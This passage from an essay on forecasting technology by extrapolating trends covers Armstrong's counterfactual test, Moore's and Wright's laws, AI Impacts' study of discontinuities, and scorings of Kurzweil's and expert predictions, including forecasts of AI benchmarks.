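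### Testing a trend by changing history

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a different test in *Counterfactual resiliency test for non-causal models* (2012). A non-causal model extends a past pattern without explaining it. Armstrong imagines changes to history that are irrelevant under the model, then uses everything else people know about the world to judge what would follow. A plausible change that would alter only the model's forecast or only the real outcome counts against the model.

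His simplest example is a claim that the West was bound to dominate the world four centuries after Martin Luther published his theses in 1517. Another monk could have made the same protest in 1217 and been burned at the stake for it, with little effect on later history. By the same reasoning, the West would then have been bound to dominate the world in 1617. Or an asteroid could have landed in the English Channel soon after Luther published his theses.

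Armstrong applied the test to a model by the economist Robin Hanson, who sees human brains, hunting, farming and industry as a series of jumps in the rate of growth. Hanson uses the intervals between the jumps and the growth rates after them to infer that another jump will come about three centuries after the industrial revolution. The economy would then double every week or two. Only AI or brain emulations (working copies of human brains in software) could plausibly make it grow that fast.

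Armstrong thinks this model fails in both ways. A different climate could have delayed farming almost indefinitely, and more species suited to domestication could have brought it forward. Either change would move Hanson's date, but neither has much to do with how hard it is to copy a brain. Conversely, if humans had descended from a hibernating species, their brains might have been easy to preserve and slice, and emulations might have arrived in the 1960s or 1970s without any change to the earlier history of growth.

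Kurzweil's model fails for similar reasons. His milestones begin with the origin of life, so asteroids and drifting continents could have changed the intervals between them, and the eruption of the Toba volcano about 74,000 years ago could have killed every human. Moore's law passes, since Armstrong doesn't think the doubling would clearly have stopped if Intel had gone bankrupt early, silicon had been scarce or nobody had discovered how to print circuits with light.

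Several readers thought he had been gentler with Moore's law than with the others. One pointed out that an asteroid that killed half of humanity in 1985 would have ended it, as would a worldwide conversion to Amish principles. A reply defended the difference on the grounds that a model has to withstand the kinds of events in its own record. Kurzweil's record includes several mass extinctions, so another one shouldn't matter if the model is correct. The record of Moore's law includes recessions, which seem not to have affected it. The reply conceded that communist countries had no Moore's law of their own, so the law might hold only in a market economy.

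This principle is reasonable, but it sets an easier test for trends with short, peaceful histories. Moore's law was under fifty years old in 2012, and no world war had occurred in that time.

Other readers offered simpler explanations for the verdicts. Moore's law had about 25 repetitions and Hanson's model had four, so the test might only reflect the number of cases. Chip makers also used the law as a target, which would help to sustain the trend. Someone replied that a target cannot be the whole explanation, because otherwise the industry could have doubled transistor counts every month by aiming to. Medicine could likewise have cured ageing by 2000 by deciding in 1950 to do so.

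The most damaging complaint was about who decides what is plausible. Armstrong finds it easy to imagine an industrial revolution in ancient Greece, which had simple steam engines. A reader answered that Greece lacked much of what made them useful in Britain, including cheap coal and mines that needed pumping. The reader also cited the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887, which looked for an effect of the Earth's motion on the speed of light. Anyone who didn't know that it required very finely made screws could imagine it happening a century earlier. Someone extrapolating a simple trend of improving technology would put it at about the right date "without knowing why".

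Ignorance can also make a trend look more robust than it is. Armstrong treats the cause of Moore's law as unknown, so he has trouble thinking of anything that would break it. Someone who knows more about chips could point out that heated silicon grows a stable insulating layer of oxide, while germanium, which was used in many early transistors, does not. If silicon had behaved like germanium, integrated circuits would probably have improved more slowly. A trend may therefore pass the test only because the person applying it could not find the weak point.

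### The line from mainframe to mobile

Armstrong's test is still useful for Thompson's line, because it separates the parts of his argument that depend on accidents from those that don't. Suppose telephone companies everywhere had given homes a terminal like France's Minitel in the early 1980s, and few people had bought personal computers. The middle stage would then have been a terminal connected to a shared machine. Chips and radio would still have improved, and people would still have wanted their messages away from home. A pocket device connected to a data centre would probably have arrived anyway, though perhaps later, because data centres would not have had cheap processors descended from those in PCs.

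So the trend would still have the same direction after this change, but the stages would be different. A new stage also wouldn't necessarily bring a new dominant company, since the telephone companies might have run the terminals, the data centres and the mobile networks, and stayed dominant throughout.

The forecast that no large shift would follow does much worse. Researchers trained the neural networks that led to today's chatbots on graphics cards, which were cheap and powerful because millions of people bought them to play video games. If games had stayed simple, that research might have come a decade later, and the forecast would have looked right for most of the 2020s. If the research had come a decade sooner, the large shift might have happened before Thompson wrote. Mainframes, personal computers and phones could have followed one another much as they did in each case, so whether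 the forecast came true depended on the timing of that research, which the line leaves out.

A reader could have reached this conclusion in 2020, without hindsight, by imagining software that wrote good programs from a spoken request. Even without knowing whether anyone would build it, the reader could have seen that the three stages had no bearing on how likely it was to be built. Thompson's claim about access does pass the test, but only because no change in history could make access more than continuous.

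### Curves that outlast their explanations

A trend can fail Armstrong's test and still continue. Some forecasters think a rising curve deserves considerable trust even when nobody can explain it. Their reason is that when critics correctly show that the curve's current driver has a limit, something else tends to take over and the curve keeps rising. Optical lithography is a good example, because larger lenses and finer process control helped carry it far past the limit that experts had predicted in 1977.

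This might happen often because existing obstacles are concrete and easy to describe, while the ways around them may not have been invented yet. The commonly cited driver may also be only one result of a broader cause, such as the profit to be made from a better chip. When one method stops working, that profit is still available, so engineers try another.

Alexander applies the idea to AI in his essay on new paradigms. If larger language models stopped improving, he expects that the leading companies would spend a few confused months trying proposals they already had, and that progress would then resume where it had stopped. This could happen, but only if one of the proposals worked. His list of landmarks has a 43-year gap between the multilayer perceptron, an early neural network, in 1967 and modern deep learning in 2010. He argues that the field now has far more researchers, which should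 shorten the wait but doesn't limit how long it could be.

Sceptics reply that a replacement need not arrive on time, so a chain of S-curves can have flat stretches of any length. AI research went through two "winters", usually dated 1974–1980 and 1987–2000, when interest and funding collapsed. (Defenders of extrapolation answer that the winters are hard to see on a chart of computer chess performance.) World population is another counterexample. Its percentage growth peaked about sixty years ago, and it has since risen in a nearly straight line, by roughly a billion every twelve years.

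A forecast can be badly wrong when it treats a lasting change in a trend as temporary. Spain's economy grew by more than 3% a year in the decade before the financial crisis. An observer in 2009 who expected a quick return to that rate would have forecast growth of about 40% over the next ten years. The economy was still shrinking in 2013, and it grew by only about 11% over those ten years.

Both sides accept that exponential growth must end. A thousand people whose numbers grew by 0.9% a year would outnumber the atoms in the observable universe after about 20,000 years. But the limit could be one doubling away or a hundred. The two sides disagree about how strongly a curve's past rise suggests that it will keep rising, and the answer depends on which other curves it should be compared with. Extrapolation worked for Moore's law and failed for Spanish output, but people chose both examples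 after they knew how they turned out.

### Forecasts built from inputs

A forecaster can avoid much of this argument by identifying the resources a trend depends on. AI progress needs chips, electricity, money and data, and people can estimate how much of each will be available. Alexander reports that forecasters who model these inputs expect that developers can keep scaling up at the current rate for another few years by building more data centres. They are less sure whether AI systems that help with research would speed up progress after that.

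The forecast of a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 that accompanied METR's revised chart is a recent example of this method. It relies on the share of computing that goes to reinforcement learning. Suppose a developer has 100 units of computing and uses 3 of them for reinforcement learning. If that amount grows tenfold a year while total computing triples, reinforcement learning will use 30 units out of 300 after one year and 300 out of 900 after two. In the third year it would need 3,000 units, but the developer would have only 2,700 in total. From then on, reinforcement learning can grow no faster than total computing. With real figures, the same calculation gives a date for the slowdown and a rate of growth afterwards, neither of which anyone could get from the shape of the curve.

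Money sets a similar limit. If the $725 billion of capital spending that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned for 2026 doubled every year, it would reach $5.8 trillion in 2029, or roughly a sixth of US economic output. Spending could hardly keep doubling for long after that, however regular its growth had been. By contrast, the age-based rule would give a seven-year-old trend, regardless of its cost, a 70% chance of lasting until 2029 and an even chance of lasting until 2033.

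Forecasts based on inputs can also be wrong, because an input can look fixed when it isn't. Alexander notes that researchers have repeatedly found new ways to generate training data when the supply seemed to be running out. Better algorithms can also get more out of the same chips, so progress may continue after spending levels off.

The larger difficulty is predicting what the inputs will produce. AI developers rely on scaling laws, which describe how regularly a model's errors fall as it gets more computing and data. Alexander says nobody understands why these laws hold, and he allows that they might stop holding. A forecast of AI ability based on inputs therefore still extends an unexplained pattern, though one that links ability to computing instead of to dates. Moravec was right about how much computing people would have but wrong about what it would let robots do. Moore was in a better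 position in 1975 because multiplying the three sources of growth he had identified gave the quantity he wanted to forecast.

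## How well technology extrapolation has done

Moravec's forecasts of computing power came true, but his forecasts about robots did not. Researchers who have scored many technology forecasts have mostly found a similar split. Trends in a measured quantity, such as the cost of a product, have often continued at roughly the same rate for a decade or more. Predictions of which inventions would come into use have done worse, except in computing, and are much harder to score.

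### Formulas for falling costs

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared six formulas for predicting costs on 62 technologies, including beer, aluminium, transistors and solar panels. The records covered 10 to 39 years. The two most relevant formulas here are Moore's law, generalized to any product, and Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 after studying aircraft production. Under Moore's law, cost falls by a constant percentage every year. Under Wright's law, it falls by a constant percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. The other four formulas used the current year's production, combined two of these quantities or delayed the effect of production by a year.

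For each technology, the team chose a past date, fitted each formula to the data from before that date, and compared its forecasts with later costs. The formula that combined time with total production fitted past costs well but forecast later ones so erratically that the team dropped it. The other five formulas gave 37,745 forecast errors.

Errors grew with the forecasting horizon in much the same way for all five. The square root of the error, with the error expressed as a base-ten logarithm, started at 0.16 to 0.19 and rose by 0.024 to 0.028 for each year ahead. The midpoints of these ranges give the following typical errors.

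| Years ahead | Typical ratio between forecast and actual cost |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 3.0 |

If a product gets 4% cheaper every year, its cost falls by a factor of 1.5 in ten years, so a typical error would be as large as the expected change. If its cost halves every two years, it falls by a factor of 32 in the same period, and the same error would be small by comparison. Errors for computer hardware tend to be larger than average, but its costs also fall much faster.

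Wright's law did best, but its advantage over Moore's law was only borderline statistically significant. Technologies differed from one another about ten times as much as the formulas did. The two laws perform alike because total production usually grows exponentially. If production doubles every three years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, the cost falls by 20% every three years, as Moore's law would also predict.

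Even so, the two laws lead to different policies. A government that wants cheaper solar panels can just wait if Moore's law is right, but if Wright's law is right, it can make them cheaper by buying more. Past forecasts can't show which law is right about the cause as long as production grows at a steady rate.

Lafond and colleagues compared the two laws again on their 51 products, using the same kind of test as Farmer and Lafond, with forecasts up to 20 years ahead. Wright's law gave only slightly better forecasts, even though they used the actual production figures for the years being forecast, which a real forecaster wouldn't have. When one law's forecast for a product was badly wrong, the other's was usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount. For solar panels, the two forecasts were almost identical, with the logarithm of the cost falling by 0.1209 a year under Wright's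 law and 0.1213 under Moore's.

Their formula for the expected error also implies that Wright's law is less reliable when a crash programme speeds up production, which is the main case in which a government would want to use it instead of Moore's law. For a ten-year forecast based on five yearly changes, the typical error is about 5.5 times the size of a normal yearly shock to costs if total production keeps growing at its past rate, the same as for Moore's law. If a crash programme doubles that growth rate, the typical error rises to about 9.5 times the size of a normal shock, because any mistake about how production affects costs then counts twice as much.

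### The missing failures

These tests cover technologies that someone thought worth recording for years. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten unbroken years of cost and production data, which excluded products that failed sooner. Lafond and colleagues took most of their data from published studies of experience curves and, like Farmer and Lafond, kept only products whose costs had fallen significantly. They warn that their sample is probably strongly biased.

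Suppose 100 new technologies each get cheaper for five years, and then 40 stall and their makers give up while the other 60 keep improving. A researcher who later looks for long records will find mainly the 60, and will conclude that extrapolation nearly always works. An investor who had relied on extrapolation in year five would have been wrong 40 times out of 100. Nobody knows what proportion of technologies really stall, because few people collect data on trends that ended early.

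Some old and important technologies have no trend to extrapolate. Farmer and Lafond show that the inflation-adjusted price of coal has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years and ended up roughly where it was in 1890. The cost of nuclear electricity in the United States roughly doubled or tripled over about the same decades in which solar panels became more than 2,000 times cheaper.

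Forecasts of how widely people will adopt a technology have a similar problem. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) describe past adoption forecasts as unreliable and offer a method whose accuracy they measured on 120 mature technologies. But mature technologies have already survived most of their S-curve, so the measured accuracy may not apply to a young one that could still fail. The forecast ranges are also wide. Their 90% range for global solar generation in 2050 is about 18 to 290 petawatt-hours, a factor of 16.

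### Sudden jumps in a trend

A trend can also break because progress suddenly speeds up. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the research group kept updating until 2020, looked for such jumps in 38 trends. (Grace (2020), who wrote a summary for the group, counts 37.)

AI Impacts measured each jump by how many years of earlier progress it was worth. Suppose a quantity stood at 600 five years ago and had been growing by 2 a year. If an invention takes it to 800, the gain of 200 equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Five years of that progress was expected anyway, so the jump is worth 95 years. AI Impacts called a jump large if it was worth at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new value plainly departed from it, which was a matter of judgement. Ten events met both conditions.

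| Event | Quantity that jumped | Size of the jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| The steamship Great Eastern, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
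| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by an object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
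| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

None of the ten involved computers. AI Impacts found no jump of even ten years in the ratings of chess programs between 1984 and 2018, or in several measures of telecommunications capacity. It also found none in image recognition in 2012, when the neural network AlexNet beat all its competitors, although the trend was estimated from only two earlier years of results.

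The definition makes large jumps in computing almost impossible. If a quantity doubles every two years, a ten-year jump would put it at 32 times its trend value, and a hundred-year jump would put it at about a million billion times. An invention in computing could therefore change people's lives and still not count as a jump. Large jumps are easier when earlier progress was slow, as it was for the tallest structures, which took seven thousand years to grow from 5 to 13 metres before the Pyramid of Djoser reached 62.5 metres.

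The size of a jump also depends on the curve and the quantity chosen. Royal Navy ships had been growing roughly along a hyperbola that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. The Great Eastern was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve, rather than 400. It lost money, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for forty years. The first telegraph cable was a huge advance for short messages, but it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

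The first transatlantic flight shows that a careful extrapolation can miss a new kind of machine. Passenger liners had been getting gradually faster for about eighty years. Aeroplanes were getting faster too, but they couldn't carry enough fuel to cross the ocean, so they had no effect on the record for the crossing. When a modified bomber crossed in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Nobody could have predicted this from the speeds of liners alone, but someone who also followed the range and speed of aircraft could have. Similarly, the language models behind chatbots improved for years before they were good enough for most people to use, and a history of access to computers would not have included them.

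AI Impacts (2019) picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, starting from about ninety suggestions, many of which came from personal contacts and from questions its staff posted on Facebook and Quora. About a third of the trends it studied had at least one large, robust jump, which is probably more than in technology generally. But the group may also have missed some jumps, because it studied some trends over only part of their history. Large, robust jumps made up only about 1.4% of new data points but contributed 14% of all progress.

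A jump may also be a sign of faster progress to come. The growth rate changed sharply in fifteen of the trends, and in fourteen of these at least one sharp change coincided with a jump. After the superconductor of 1987, for example, the record temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year, compared with 0.41 before. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking, but if it holds up, forecasting from the old trend line after a jump would often be a mistake.

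### Lists of future inventions

Famous failed predictions are a poor guide to how well people forecast inventions, because people repeat them for their comic value. A list in Communications of the ACM includes a 1949 magazine's suggestion that computers might one day have only 1,000 vacuum tubes and weigh only 1.5 tons, compared with the ENIAC's 18,000 tubes and 30 tons. The magazine was right that computers would shrink, but assumed they would still use tubes. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* accepts that forecasts are usually too optimistic, but notes that computers and wireless telephones did better than even some of their inventors and promoters expected.

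A complete list of predictions from one date is better evidence. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, published a list of 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel of technologists and futurists score all of them, a method that the grant-maker Coefficient Giving later found reasonable. The panel judged fewer than half of the predictions good and timely. The share was about 80% in computing and communications and below half in every other field.

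Kahn and Wiener correctly predicted that businesses would use computers everywhere and that people would have them at home and use them to communicate with the outside world. They also suggested pocket telephones. Their failed predictions include artificial moons to light large areas at night and people hibernating for months or years. The successful computing predictions described what people would do, without specifying which machines they would use or who would sell them.

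Albright recommends basing forecasts on sustained trends in underlying technologies, where falling costs let more people experiment, which helps keep the trend going. This fits computing very well, but it would have been harder to apply in 1967. Aircraft had just had their fastest decade of progress, and a forecaster who trusted recent trends would have expected rapid progress in both aircraft and chips. Albright's advice would have helped only if the forecaster could tell that the cost of flying fast would not fall the way the cost of computing did.

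In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), Fye and colleagues tested whether nine features of a forecast were related to its accuracy. Only two had a statistically significant effect. Quantitative forecasts were more accurate than those based on judgement, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. But the events that experts predicted were the most likely to happen eventually. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are better at predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods at predicting when.

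The comparison is not entirely fair to the experts, who tend to get harder questions. People usually extrapolate when they have years of data on an existing technology, and ask experts about things that nobody has built yet. Tsai and colleagues report that no method is generally accepted as the best, since the choice depends on the data and experts available and on what the forecast is for.

### Scoring Kurzweil's predictions

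Kurzweil made well over a hundred predictions for 2009 and about as many for 2019 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). In 2010 he scored the 2009 predictions himself, counting 147 and rating 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. Combining the first two groups gives the 86% success rate that his supporters often cite.

Stuart Armstrong, who devised the counterfactual test described earlier, asked volunteers to score the same set of predictions and published the results in 2013. The volunteers judged about as many predictions false as true. Armstrong considered this a good result for ten-year predictions about so many aspects of life, but it is far below 86%.

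Much of the difference comes from how generously the scorer reads each prediction. Kurzweil predicted that computers in 2009 would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery. He counted the prediction as correct, partly because people carried phones in their pockets and clipped music players to their clothes. A stricter reader would say that a phone in a pocket is not embedded in clothing. Kurzweil could reply that he correctly foresaw people wearing or carrying computers all day, which was the important part. Both readings are defensible, but the generous one credits him with predicting the general trend when he had predicted a particular product.

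The predictions for 2019 did much worse. Armstrong divided them into 105 statements and had 34 volunteers score them in 2020. More than half of the verdicts were an outright "false". Kurzweil had expected $1,000, in 1999 dollars, to buy about 20 million billion calculations a second by 2019. That is about 300 times the 32-bit performance that the same money bought in graphics cards in 2020. Many of his other predictions for 2019 depended on hardware that powerful, and on people wanting the products he imagined.

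### Experts and trend lines

For some technologies, following the data would clearly have worked better than following the experts. Farmer and Lafond cite a study showing that forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. But Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, concludes that energy experts' forecasts have systematically underestimated the technologies most important for replacing fossil fuels. So we can't correct for the experts' errors by assuming that they are always too optimistic or always too cautious.

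Experts have mostly underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for specialists and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting competitions. It published the early results in 2025 in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The table shows the average probability each group had assigned to what happened on the four questions about AI benchmarks.

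| Test for AI | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Four results are too few to show that either the superforecasters or the specialists are generally bad at forecasting, especially since one unexpected improvement in language models could raise the scores on all four tests. But the superforecasters gave the observed results less than half the probability that the specialists did, so their skill at forecasting politics and economics did not make up for knowing less about AI.

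METR's chart allows a rough comparison between trend lines and expert forecasts. If the news reports about GPT-6 Astra are right, METR's original seven-month trend, extended from November 2025, overestimated the wait for a 40-hour time horizon by a factor of about two. In 2022, the median specialist expected AI to reach the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2035. AI systems from OpenAI and Google reached it in July 2025. The wait was three years, so the specialists overestimated it by a factor of nearly three and the superforecasters by a factor of more than four.

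By this measure the trend line did better than either group. But it forecast less than a year ahead, while the experts forecast three years ahead, and shorter forecasts are usually more accurate. METR also offered three slopes, and nobody knew in advance which would come closest. In 2022, no series of dated measurements existed for the Olympiad question, so a forecaster using a trend line would first have had to judge which quantity to extend and what level of it would be enough for a gold medal.
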